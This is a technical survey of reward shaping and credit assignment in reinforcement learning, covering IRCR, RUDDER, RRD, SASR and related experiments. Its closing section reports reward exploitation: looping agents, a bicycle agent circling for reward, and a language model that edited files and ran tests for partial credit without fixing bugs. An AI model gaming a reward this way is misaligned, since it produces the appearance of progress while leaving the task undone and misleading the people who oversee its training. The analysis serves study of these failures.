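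### Why refinement can still be the better choice

Gangwani and colleagues also favor refinement because the agent usually doesn't need precise rewards everywhere, a reason they consider perhaps more important than the difficulty of coverage. If the goal in a grid is always to the right of the start, errors in the left half do no harm as long as the reward discourages the agent from going there. Refining the reward during training concentrates the data in the areas the agent visits.

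They illustrate this with the 50-by-50 grid, mapping the guidance rewards after 100, 2,000 and 15,000 episodes of tabular IRCR. An arrow on each tile shows the action with the highest guidance reward, and its length shows the size of that reward. Over time, reasonable arrows appear along the diagonal from the start to the goal. The arrows remain imprecise in the top-left and bottom-right regions, but the agent doesn't need those regions to learn the task.

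This argument works unusually well in an open grid, where all routes that move only towards the goal are equally short and the agent loses nothing by ignoring two corners. If a wall crossed the diagonal with its only gap in the top left, precise rewards there would matter a great deal. The agent also explored heavily, taking half of its actions at random at the start and gradually fewer after that. In this grid, Gangwani and colleagues compared IRCR only with Q-learning on the task reward. IRCR did better, but the comparison does not show how a fixed guidance reward would have done.

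The condition that the reward must discourage the agent from going the wrong way can also cause a less obvious problem. Refinement tends to correct a reward that is too high for a useless region, because the agent goes there and collects poor returns, which lower the average. But if the reward for a useful region is too low, the agent stays away and collects no returns that could raise it, so the error persists unless the agent explores. The error about a₃ was an underestimate of this kind.

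With some exploration, refinement can also solve the bridge problem. An agent trained on the first version of the reward already prefers the safe action everywhere on the bridge, because falling earns nothing, so it will usually cross when it steps onto the bridge by chance. Each crossing adds a return of 10 to the averages along the way, and eventually the bridge has a higher total than the detour.

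Gangwani and colleagues explain why this process should improve the policy by comparing it to the cross-entropy method. This method draws a population of policies from a normal distribution, measures each one's average return, and uses the best few to set the mean and variance of the next population, which pushes returns up from one round to the next. In IRCR, past policies produce the trajectories, and guidance rewards are higher for state-action pairs that occurred in trajectories with higher returns. Since guidance rewards correlate positively with returns, a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards should tend to do better than the past policies did on average.

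This holds in the two-policy example, which also shows how little the argument guarantees. Across the original 20 episodes, the correlation between a trajectory's return and the sum of its guidance rewards is 0.78. The old episodes average a return of 1.5, and an agent trained on the guidance rewards gets 2. The best return is 3, but without exploration every later round would produce 2 again. The cross-entropy method also compares whole policies, so it can't credit a₄ for return that came from a₂.

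Gangwani and colleagues call their account of convergence qualitative and leave the theory to future work. A proof would have to deal with a moving learning target, because Q-learning bootstraps from its own changing estimates and refinement also changes the reward. Bahrpeyma notes that the main theorem on added rewards that change over time doesn't address how learning behaves when such rewards are combined with neural networks, bootstrapping and replay.

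With a table, the shaping rewards largely settle on their own as returns accumulate. Adding a return R to an average r_g of N earlier returns changes the average by (R − r_g)/(N + 1). If a pair's average is 0.4 and the agent then makes a perfect attempt, worth 1 after rescaling, the average rises by 0.06 when N is 9 and by 0.0006 when N is 999. Early changes can still matter because Q-values sum discounted rewards over many steps. At γ = 0.99, a rise of 0.06 at every step of a long route raises its correct Q-values by about 6.

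The same damping makes old mistakes slow to disappear. In the two-policy example, the agent needed eight trials of a₃ only because the 20 old episodes stayed in the data. Without them, one trial would have been enough. A replay buffer of limited size drops old episodes, so it corrects such errors faster, but its averages use less data and never fully converge.

### Rewards from related tasks and demonstrations

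A designer can avoid the exploratory phase if a useful reward is available from somewhere else. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, learned one from a family of related tasks. They add a shaping reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward, where the potential Φ gives each state a number. The ideal potential is V*(s), the highest return the agent can expect from state s. The expected reward for an action then becomes

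r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, a′)

where Q* stands for the Q-values of the best policy and the maximum is over all actions a′. This is 0 for the best action and negative for every other, so the agent learns of a mistake as soon as it makes one.

Nobody knows V* for a new task in advance, so Zou and colleagues trained a network on many sampled tasks so that its initial estimates on a new one would be close to V*. In each round, they trained copies of the network for one step on each of several tasks, then moved the original towards the updated copies. On a new task, the agent can use the learned potential unchanged or keep updating it as it learns.

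They tested both versions on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, with pole lengths that varied by a factor of twenty. With the unchanged potential, a newly initialised agent reached the maximum return of 200 while an identical agent without shaping was still below it. The potential also helped agents that could choose any force, although training had used only two fixed forces. With the updated potential, agents typically reached 200 after four learning steps, compared with eight for MAML, a standard meta-learning method that started from the same network. Both versions also sped up learning on new grid mazes, where the only reward came at the goal.

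These results don't show whether updating the potential is better than freezing it, because the agents that updated it also started with a trained network for choosing actions, while those with the frozen potential started from random weights. The learning curves also leave out the preparation, which for CartPole took 500 rounds with ten tasks each. The method makes sense for a designer who expects many tasks with the same kind of state, such as a series of mazes, but it doesn't help with a single unfamiliar task.

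A shaping reward can also come from demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses an expert's behaviour to prepare a reward before the agent starts to learn online. It shows that the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing an action is a shaping reward, equivalent to the expert's unknown true reward up to a potential term. An action that the expert would almost never take gets a very negative reward. Like any reward built from a fixed data set, this one depends on how well the data cover the states that the agent will visit.

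Demonstrations can also guide a reward that keeps changing. In *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the agent starts with a few recorded attempts, or only one, which show the states but not the actions. Each new trajectory τ gets a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the nearest demonstration. Its importance is this weight times a mixture of two returns:

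I(τ) = ω(τ) × [αR(τ) + βR(τ_E)], with α + β = 1

Here τ_E is the nearest demonstration, and β is a mixing constant, not the behaviour policy. The guidance reward for a state-action pair is the average importance of the current policy's trajectories that pass through the same state, or the same position if the designer compares only positions.

Unlike IRCR, this method can guide the agent even when every attempt returns 0, because attempts that come closer to the demonstration still get a higher reward. It also uses only trajectories from the current policy, which avoids the error from mixing policies but leaves less data for each average. Better trajectories can replace the original demonstrations during training, so a mediocre demonstration needn't limit the agent permanently.

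Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that rewards can be imprecise away from the useful region, which for them means far from the demonstrations. They prove a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy, but the proof assumes that every action's advantage under the guidance reward is at least some positive multiple of its advantage under the task reward. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. This assumes most of what a designer would want to establish. The guidance rewards in the two-policy example violate the assumption, since a₃ is better than average under the task reward but worse under the guidance reward.

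### Fixed and growing sets of successes

The closest recent comparison of fixed and refreshed rewards comes from robotics. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a network called a discriminator to tell state-action pairs in successful episodes from those in failed ones. If f(s, a) is its estimate that a pair comes from a success, the agent trains on

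r(s, a) = task reward + λ × log[ f(s, a) / (1 − f(s, a)) ]

with limits on the size of the logarithm. The constant λ sets the weight of the extra term, which is positive for pairs that are more typical of success than of failure. New episodes join the successes or failures as they arrive, and the discriminator continues to train on both.

They compared this with a variant whose only positive examples were successes from the policy's first attempts. Both versions started from policies that had already learned some skill by imitation, and both kept the task reward. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the version that kept adding successes learned faster or ended with a higher success rate, finishing above 80%. On three tasks from RoboCasa, another kitchen benchmark, it reached about 90%, while the variant and the other methods failed to improve on the initial policy.

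A lack of early successes probably explains part of the difference. On four of the LIBERO tasks, the initial policy succeeded in only 1% to 3% of attempts, and Tsao and colleagues collected 20 attempts before training. At those rates, the chance that all 20 fail is between 54% and 82%. A method that learns only from successes collected before training may then have none to learn from.

The variant also did not freeze the reward completely, because it counted every later episode as a negative example, even the successful ones. As the agent improved, the discriminator learned to give lower scores to the behaviour that led to success. In a separate experiment, Tsao and colleagues mixed successful episodes into the negative examples and found that this slowed learning. The comparison with this variant favours refreshing the reward, but it can't separate the benefit of adding new successes from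 the harm of mislabelling them. A cleaner test would have compared refreshing with a discriminator trained once and then left unchanged.

When Tsao and colleagues gave the agent 200 successful demonstrations at the start, the advantage disappeared. On two simpler simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, the method performed about as well as GAIL, an imitation method that keeps the demonstrations as its only positive examples and ignores the task reward. They suggest that the two methods' discriminators saw similar data, because an agent starting from scratch fails at first, and that a few successes were enough to recognise success in such simple tasks. This fits the argument about coverage, that refreshing helps most when the first data contain few examples of what the agent needs to learn.

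### Refreshing at intervals

A designer can also hold the reward fixed for a while, recompute it, and repeat. Bahrpeyma calls each interval with a constant reward an epoch. Within an epoch, the agent's Q-values can adjust to the latest reward. The designer can also save each version of the reward and check whether it improved the task score before computing the next. Transitions in the replay buffer may still carry rewards from an earlier epoch, so the designer has to decide whether to recompute them. Tsao and colleagues also update their discriminator periodically, making a set number of updates after every fixed number of steps.

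In the two-policy example, the length of an epoch determines when the agent switches to a₃. If it recomputes the reward after every episode, it switches after about 76 episodes. If it recomputes every 100 episodes, it switches after 100 and loses about one point in most of the 24 episodes between. Recomputing only once, after 50 episodes, would be worse than either, because the averages are then 1.80 for a₃ and 1.96 for a₄, and freezing the reward would make this wrong ranking permanent.

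*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a schedule that refines the reward first and then freezes it. The rewards are short programs written by a language model, not averages of past returns, but the question of timing is the same. An agent trains on the first version for 500 episodes, and the language model revises the program based on the results. This cycle runs up to three times. A new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version, so the process needs up to 50% more episodes than training on the first version alone.

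On DoorKey-8×8, a grid task where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the average success rate was 58.3% with a single version of the shaping reward and 97.6% with revisions. On KeyCorridor, a similar task, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, though results varied widely between runs. But the revision prompts also listed common mistakes in reward design, which the prompt for the single version did not. When Wang, Tang and colleagues gave both conditions the same advice, revision showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from the better prompt.

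Revision can also make a good reward worse. One of their automatic checks raises an alarm when the shaped reward is high but the success rate is low. The agent may then be collecting bonuses without solving the task, or it may be making progress but not have succeeded yet. In a test with three runs per condition, removing this check raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Trial length seemed to matter too. Average success on KeyCorridor was 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, again with three runs each. These samples are too small to establish the best length, but they suggest that a designer who plans to freeze the reward should first run trials long enough to show what behavior it produces.

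## Other ways to split a return, and what the experiments show

IRCR gives every step of a trajectory the same credit and relies on averaging to separate useful steps from useless ones. In the two-policy example, this wrongly gave a₄ credit for points that a₂ had earned. Other methods estimate what each step contributed, usually by training an extra neural network. They can avoid that error, and they outperform IRCR in most of the later experiments. But those experiments mainly use simulated walking robots, where equal credit is often close to correct.

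### Rewarding changes in the predicted return

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a network to predict the return after every step, using everything that has happened in the trajectory so far. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

r̃ₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

Here Ĝₜ is the prediction after step t, and the prediction before the first step counts as 0. If a robot's predicted score rises from 6 to 8 when it gets past an obstacle, that move earns a reward of 2. When these rewards are added up, every prediction except the last cancels out, so the total is the network's final prediction, which equals the return if the network is accurate.

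*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes training one such network, an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory. Its forget gate is disabled so that it can't erase early events. Training reduces both the squared error of the final prediction and the average squared error of the predictions after every step. Without the second error, the network could make no useful predictions until the last step, and the agent would still get its whole reward there.

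The two-policy example shows what RUDDER changes. The first action adds 0 points (a₁) or 2 (a₂), and the second adds 1 (a₃) or 0 (a₄), but the agent observes only the total. In the 20 old episodes, the return averages 0.9 after a₁ and 2.1 after a₂. An accurate network predicts these averages after the first action and the exact return after the second. The table shows RUDDER's resulting rewards for the two steps, next to IRCR's guidance rewards and a least-squares fit.

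| Actions | Episodes | Return | Guidance rewards | RUDDER | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₃ | 9 | 1 | 0.9, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 1 |
| a₂, a₄ | 9 | 2 | 2.1, 1.8 | 2.1, −0.1 | 2, 0 |
| a₁, a₄ | 1 | 0 | 0.9, 1.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 0, 0 |
| a₂, a₃ | 1 | 3 | 2.1, 1.2 | 2.1, 0.9 | 2, 1 |

With RUDDER, a₃ earns exactly one point more than a₄ after either first action, which is the true difference. The two rewards also add up to the return in every row.

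But the reward for a₃ now depends on the first action, which the state doesn't record. The best policies don't change, because the total stays the same, and *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves this even when the agent sees only part of the state. The dependence can still make learning harder. Ren and colleagues add that predicting a distant return is difficult in itself, and that RUDDER needs trajectories from the current policy, so it benefits less from a replay buffer than IRCR does.

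Newer methods also keep the total reward fixed but use other criteria to place it. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves it to the events that explain an outcome, then moves part of it back to the earlier events that explain those. *RREDCoT* warns that several variants of GRPO reweight the parts of a language model's answer without keeping the total fixed, which changes the best policy.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) is closer to IRCR. It divides each outcome among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed. The method measures each action's contribution against what a baseline policy would have done. The reward for a state-action pair is the action's average share over the trajectories that visit the pair, which is the guidance reward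 formula with the action's share in place of the whole return. The paper proves that these shares produce the same expected policy gradient as crediting every action with the whole outcome. For an agent that learns directly from this gradient, any advantage would therefore have to come from less noisy updates.

### Fitting rewards that add up to the return

A more direct approach is to look for a reward function r̂(s, a) whose sum over each trajectory matches its return. Least-squares return decomposition trains a network to minimise

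L_RD = E[ (R(τ) − the sum of r̂(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps of τ)² ]

In the two-policy example, this recovers the true rewards, as the table shows, up to a constant that could be moved from the first step to the second. It does so even though the old policies produced some combinations nine times as often as others. But the two rare episodes are necessary, because without them the data contain only a₁ with a₃ and a₂ with a₄, and any split of their returns of 1 and 2 points between the two steps fits perfectly. An even split would give a₃ 0.5 and a₄ 1, which is the wrong order again.

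Long episodes make this problem much worse. An episode of 1,000 steps gives one equation for up to 1,000 unknown rewards, so many reward functions can fit the returns and still be useless for training. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason.

The method also assumes that the return is roughly a sum of step rewards. This is reasonable for the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes. The assumption fails in an example from IRCR's appendix, where a₁ followed by a₄ returns 3 and every other combination returns 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit predicts 2.5 for a₁ with a₄, 0.5 for a₂ with a₃, and 1.5 for the other two. This fit still ranks the best combination first, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

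### Between equal shares and an exact fit

Computing L_RD for a single return requires a prediction for every step of the trajectory, which is slow for long episodes. Ren and colleagues' randomised return decomposition (RRD) uses a random sample of K steps instead. It averages their predicted rewards, multiplies by the episode length T, and compares the result with the return. In the walking-robot experiments, T was at most 1,000, and each training batch contained four samples of K = 64 steps.

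The sampling also changes what the network learns. Ren and colleagues proved that the expected error splits into two terms:

L_RRD = L_RD + E[ T² × Var(r̂) × (1/K)(1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) ]

Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within one trajectory. The first term is smallest when the predicted rewards add up to the return, and the other penalises rewards that differ from step to step. K sets the weight of the penalty. At K = 1 the weight is 1, and the network learns IRCR's equal shares, up to scale. At K = 64 and T = 1,000 the weight is about 0.015. At K = T it is 0, which leaves plain least squares.

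The penalty arises because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the return when rewards are uneven. Suppose the rewards in a 1,000-step episode average 3 points with a standard deviation of 1, so the return is 3,000. An estimate from one random step has a standard deviation of 1,000 points, while one from 64 steps has a standard deviation of about 121. Making the rewards more even therefore reduces the network's error much more with single steps than with 64.

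In the two-policy example, setting the penalty weight to 1 by hand wrongly ranks a₄ above a₃. Below a weight of about 0.23, a₃ ranks higher, and at 0.015 it leads by 0.82 points instead of the true 1. A small penalty therefore barely distorts rewards that the data determine well, and it selects a smooth solution when several fit the data.

The penalty seems to help in practice. Ren and colleagues also ran a version of RRD that subtracts an estimate of the penalty, so that it minimises L_RD alone. This version learned more slowly and ended with worse policies in most of their tasks.

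### Cutting trajectories and simplifying states

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, introduce Diaster, which combines features of RUDDER and least squares. They cut each trajectory at a random point and train a network to give the two pieces rewards that add up to the return. The reward for a step is the network's output for the trajectory through that step minus its output for the trajectory through the previous step. Like RUDDER's, this reward depends on the history, so another network learns its average for each state-action pair.

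When Lin and colleagues left out the averaging network, performance fell on all four tasks they tried, which is fairly direct evidence that rewards that depend on unrecorded history are hard to learn from. But averaging also has a drawback when the data come from several policies. In the two-policy example, averaging RUDDER's rewards over the old episodes gives 0.18 for a₃ and −0.18 for a₄, so the order is right but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.36.

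They also varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, the network only learns to predict whole returns, and with a cut after every step, the method becomes plain least squares. Neither extreme performed acceptably on any of the four tasks. One or five cuts worked best, so the best setting lay between two simpler methods, as with RRD.

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, address the shortage of data by simplifying the input. In their method, LaRe, a language model (GPT-4o) reads a description of the task and state variables, then writes a short program that turns each state and action into a few relevant features. For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, these include its height and stability. A small network, trained by least squares, converts the features into rewards.

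The humanoid's state contains 376 numbers, which the programs reduced to between five and six features on average. The features had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true step rewards, compared with 0.20 for the original variables. With fewer irrelevant variables, the network has fewer ways to fit the returns by accident. But only 40% of the language model's programs for this robot ran at first, so LaRe sends error messages back to the model until the program works.

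### Counting successes

The methods so far all need returns that differ. Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, designed theirs, SASR, for tasks in which most attempts simply fail. It keeps the task reward and adds a shaping reward that depends on how often a state has appeared in successful attempts:

total reward = task reward + λ f(p), with p drawn from Beta(N_S + 1, N_F + 1)

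N_S and N_F count the state's appearances in successful and failed trajectories, λ sets the weight of the shaping reward, and f rescales p to a chosen range. The Beta distribution describes what we know about a probability after observing successes and failures. It is wide after few observations and narrows around the observed success rate as they accumulate.

If every return is 0 or 1, a state's success rate N_S/(N_S + N_F) is the average return of the trajectories that contain it. This is IRCR's guidance reward, computed for states instead of state-action pairs. Unlike IRCR, SASR draws a random value around this average and adds it to the task reward.

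The two methods also assign different default values to what the agent hasn't tried. A state the agent has never visited has the distribution Beta(1, 1), under which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so its mean is 0.5. After nine failures and no success, the distribution is Beta(1, 10), with a mean of about 0.09. The agent therefore has a reason to try new states even before its first success, which IRCR's default of 0 for untried pairs does not provide.

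In continuous tasks, SASR estimates the counts from nearby states, giving closer ones more weight. It stores only a tenth of the states by default, because neighbouring states in a trajectory are nearly identical and would make the estimates look more certain than they are. Each time the learner samples a transition, SASR draws a new shaping reward from the latest counts, so old transitions don't keep outdated rewards. With an approximation that speeds up the counting, training on one task took 7.2 hours, compared with 5.9 hours for soft actor-critic alone.

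### Results on walking robots

To test methods that split a return, researchers usually use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and withhold the rewards until the last step, when the agent receives the total. Gangwani and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with five random seeds per method. Soft actor-critic with IRCR learned faster than the competing methods on every task, and without IRCR it learned nothing useful.

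One competitor was GASIL, which trains a discriminator to recognise steps from the agent's best past trajectories. The other used a Transformer network to decompose returns, and Gangwani and colleagues had no results for it on three of the tasks. They suggest that both methods learned more slowly because training an extra network is unstable.

A NeurIPS referee objected that the paper by Gangwani and colleagues left out n-step returns and mixtures of one-step and Monte Carlo returns. The published version includes such baselines. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

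| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, 10-step returns | 626 ± 281 | −42 ± 29 |
| Soft actor-critic, λ-returns | 566 ± 101 | −112 ± 206 |
| TD3, task reward | 235 ± 37 | −123 ± 50 |
| TD3, IRCR | 2,981 ± 114 | 6,844 ± 918 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two TD3 rows, which differ only in the reward. The result on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, is more convincing than the one on Hopper. IRCR's rewards are never negative, so an agent can collect more of them in a longer episode. On Hopper, a fall ends the episode, so part of the gain could come just from staying upright longer. Half-Cheetah's episodes never end early, so there the agent must have learned from the differences between rewards.

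Gangwani and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm inserting a peg into a hole. At the end of each episode, the arm receives a reward that increases as the peg gets closer to the hole. Soft actor-critic scored 104 with this reward and 160 with IRCR, while random actions scored 90. IRCR clearly improved the score, but Gangwani and colleagues do not report how often the peg went in.

In a multi-agent task, three to eight rovers had to find points of interest, and harvesting a point required one to four rovers near it at the same time, depending on the experiment. TD3 learned faster and harvested more points with IRCR than with the task reward, however many rovers a point required. IRCR also got good results with C51, an algorithm that learns the distribution of returns. But C51 wasn't run on the task reward, as another referee pointed out, so we can't tell how much IRCR contributed.

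Another referee asked why there was no comparison with RUDDER. Ren and colleagues published one in 2021, on the same kind of MuJoCo tasks but with 30 runs per method, which makes it the most reliable of these comparisons. RRD generally learned faster than RUDDER, IRCR and two other methods, and usually ended with a better policy than IRCR. Larger samples generally helped, but raising the sample size K above 64 clearly improved results only on Half-Cheetah, which has the longest episodes on average.

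They also checked whether IRCR had lost because of its settings. They ran it with Gangwani and colleagues' original settings and with RRD's, which included a larger replay buffer. IRCR was more stable with the original settings in most tasks and did better with RRD's in some, but neither made it the better method overall.

In tests on four Atari games, with five runs per method and the whole score given at the end, RRD performed best in three games and IRCR in the fourth, *Road Runner*. Ren and colleagues suggest that IRCR had an advantage there because it doesn't have to learn a reward function from images.

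Diaster's 2023 results follow the same pattern. Lin and colleagues tested it on seven MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each. It beat RUDDER on all seven and learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most. RRD and IRCR were slightly ahead on HumanoidStandup, where the robot has to get up from the floor.

IRCR performed worst in a more recent comparison by Qu and colleagues. They tested LaRe on four MuJoCo tasks and six tasks with 6 to 30 agents, using five seeds each. LaRe outperformed IRCR, RRD, Diaster and plain least squares, and on some tasks it also beat agents that received the true reward at every step. They describe IRCR's performance on MuJoCo as poor and take this as a sign that steps need individual credit.

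This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Qu and colleagues used TD3, the same algorithm with which IRCR scored 6,844 on Half-Cheetah in 2020. Differences in settings or implementation could explain part of the gap, since Ren and colleagues found that IRCR's stability depends on its settings. LaRe also has a description of the task and the meaning of every state variable, which the other methods lack. Its success is a good reason to use such knowledge when it is available, but it is weaker evidence against equal credit itself.

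In each of the four papers, the newly introduced method performed best overall. Researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully, so small differences between these methods deserve little weight. The large gap between IRCR and the plain task reward is more trustworthy, because Gangwani and colleagues used the same settings for both. The 30-run comparison also reasonably supports preferring RRD to IRCR on tasks of this kind.

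### Why walking is an easy test for equal credit

Another referee of the paper by Gangwani and colleagues raised a more basic objection, doubting that good results on walking robots would carry over to other tasks. The robots can earn a high return by repeating a simple pattern that keeps them moving forward, but many other tasks, such as picking up a block and placing it somewhere, or finding a key and then opening a door, require a few different actions in the right order.

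The theorem about RRD helps explain why this objection is strong. Equal shares are exactly right when every step contributes the same amount, which is nearly true of a steady walk. Ren and colleagues found that the rewards RRD learned in these tasks correlated closely with how far the robot moved forward in each step, and Lin and colleagues found a similar relationship for Diaster. Most steps therefore deserve a high reward in a good run and a low one in a bad run, which is what equal credit gives them.

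In the room with the key and the door, almost all the credit belongs to a few steps. Suppose the agent picks up the key in one attempt out of five and opens the door in half of those attempts. Picking up the key then has an average return of 0.5, while an idle step that occurs in every attempt averages 0.1, so averaging identifies the key as useful. But a typical idle step taken with the key in hand also averages 0.5, although it contributed nothing. The method needs many attempts to identify which steps taken with the key lead to the door.

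The peg and rover tasks only partly address the objection. Inserting a peg is not repetitive, but after every attempt the arm gets a score that reflects its distance from the hole. In the rover task, most steps earn nothing, but a rover gets a small reward for coming near an unharvested point, which gives it a hint of where to go. The referee also asked about Atari games known to be hard to explore, but Gangwani and colleagues did not test any.

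### Results on sparse tasks

The experiments with SASR come closer to what the referee had in mind. Ma and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 14 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and five Atari games, with ten seeds each. In principle each task gives a reward only when the agent reaches a goal, but many scores are so high that the agent must be able to get this reward repeatedly in one episode. They compared SASR with ten other algorithms, seven of which also shape rewards, but not with IRCR or RRD.

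SASR had the highest average score on ten tasks and shared first place on two. ReLara, which trains another agent to produce the shaping rewards, scored 188 to SASR's 170 on RobotReach, where an arm has to reach a target that moves between episodes. DRND, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, scored 6,829 to SASR's 6,738 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards. Some of SASR's wins were also narrow, such as 167.1 to 166.9 on a task in which an arm pushes an object. The published margins of error describe variation between test episodes, so they don't show whether such small differences would persist over another ten training runs.

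When Ma and colleagues computed SASR's success rates for state-action pairs, its score fell from 170 to 152 on RobotReach but rose from 167 to 180 on the pushing task. These results do not support their explanation that ReLara won because it uses the agent's actions, or their suggestion that SASR could match it by including actions too.

The most useful result for judging IRCR comes from a variant of SASR without random draws. Its shaping reward is the observed success rate, which is close to IRCR's average, but the variant still adds this reward to the task reward. The table compares the variant with full SASR and with soft actor-critic, the algorithm SASR is built on.

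| Task | No shaping | Success rate only | Success rate with random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntStand | 31.6 | 54.5 | 94.9 |
| AntFar | 25.3 | 92.8 | 139.8 |
| HumanStand | 9.9 | 9.8 | 79.8 |
| HumanKeep | 2.5 | 185.0 | 195.8 |
| RobotReach | 156.5 | 110.3 | 170.2 |
| RobotPush | 0.0 | 86.8 | 167.1 |

The plain success rate clearly helped on four of the six tasks, including RobotPush, which is not a repetitive walking task. It made no difference on HumanStand and was worse than no shaping on RobotReach. So averages of past outcomes can help even when rewards are sparse, but less reliably than on the standard walking tasks. The random draws improved the score on every task. Ma and colleagues attribute this to better exploration early in training and to less confidence in success rates based on few attempts. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

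SASR also depends heavily on its settings, although Ma and colleagues describe it as robust. On AntStand, its average score was 95 with the weight λ at its default of 0.6, 36 at a weight of 0.2, and 3 at a weight of 1. Soft actor-critic scored 32 without shaping. The best weight also differed between tasks. On RobotPush, SASR scored 192 with a weight of 1 and 167 with the default.

The share of states that SASR stores mattered just as much. On RobotPush, the score was 167 when it kept a tenth of the states, 3 when it kept all of them and 2 when it kept one in a hundred. Ma and colleagues used the same default settings for all 14 tasks, but someone with a new task can't assume these defaults will work, and would have to try several settings and compare the results by task reward.

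## How an imprecise shaping reward misleads the policy or is exploited

The experiments so far compare average scores, so they don't explain how a method fails. One NeurIPS referee of Gangwani and colleagues' paper asked when IRCR would perform poorly, and another pointed out that training on a changed objective could produce unintended policies or loops. Both raised their scores after the authors replied, and the paper was accepted, but anyone who uses the method still needs to know how it can fail. Some failures come from errors in the guidance rewards, which more data can correct. Others occur even when every guidance reward is correct, because the policy that collects the most guidance reward is not the one with the best return.

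### Stalling and looping

Suppose a robot gets 1 point if it reaches its dock and 0 if it fails. It can take a 5-step route or a separate 20-step route, and both always succeed. After rescaling, every step on either route has a guidance reward of 1, so the longer route collects more. The table shows this for a discount factor of 0.9, with two possible fixes.

| Discounted total | 5 steps | 20 steps |
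|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.656 | 0.135 |
| Guidance reward | 4.10 | 8.78 |
| Guidance from discounted returns | 4.10 | 1.81 |
| Guidance from returns divided by length | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The agent takes the long route, although its true discounted value is about a fifth of the shorter route's. More data can't help, because the average for every step is already correct. During training, episodes get longer while the success rate stays the same, so a designer who watches only the success rate will miss the problem.

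The first repair is to record discounted returns, as the derivation of IRCR requires, instead of the plain sums in the published algorithm. This puts the short route ahead at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the long route scores higher again, 15.7 to 4.9. The second repair is to divide each return by the length of its episode, which puts the short route ahead at any discount factor below 1. But it doesn't stop an agent from repeating a step. At γ = 0.99, a step worth 0.05 gives a discounted total of 5 if the agent can repeat it forever.

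Repetition is possible whenever the state doesn't include the number of moves made so far. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the resulting preference for long episodes "survival bias". In its ideal case, the agent gets a reward of R for each action an expert would take and 0 for any other. The agent follows the expert most of the way, then alternates between an expert action and another action that takes it back to the previous state.

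If the attempt can go on indefinitely, this loop is worth R/(1 − γ²), while finishing the task in k more steps is worth R(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The loop is worth more when seven or fewer steps remain at γ = 0.9, and when 69 or fewer remain at γ = 0.99. The incentive to loop is therefore strongest just before the goal, where the agent has little reward left to collect by finishing.

Refining the reward during training corrects some loops. An attempt that loops until time runs out returns 0, which lowers the average for every pair in the loop. Suppose γ is 0.9, those pairs have occurred in ten successful attempts, and the dock is five steps away along a route where each step is worth 1. Leaving the loop is worth 4.10, and staying in it forever is worth ten times the loop's average, so the agent will leave after 15 failures. If the dock is only one step away, leaving is worth 1, and the agent will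 leave only after more than 90 failures. Refinement doesn't correct an agent that dawdles but docks before time runs out, because those attempts still return 1.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

A fixed shaping reward lacks even this partial correction. In a well-known example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

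Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and every move toward the goal earns 3 extra points. Moving forward and then back therefore gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this often enough earns more than one that goes straight to the goal.

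Other agents have exploited their rewards in similar ways. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In language-model training, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that partial credit for editing files and running tests led the model to do more of both without repairing any bugs.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known cases of such "positive circuits" to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) is therefore too broad in considering them inherent to reward shaping, whatever the source of the rewards. Guidance rewards are not potential-based either, but they have one advantage over the bicycle's reward, which did not depend on whether the agent ever arrived. If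 an agent trained with IRCR circles without arriving, its returns fall, and the rewards for circling eventually fall too.

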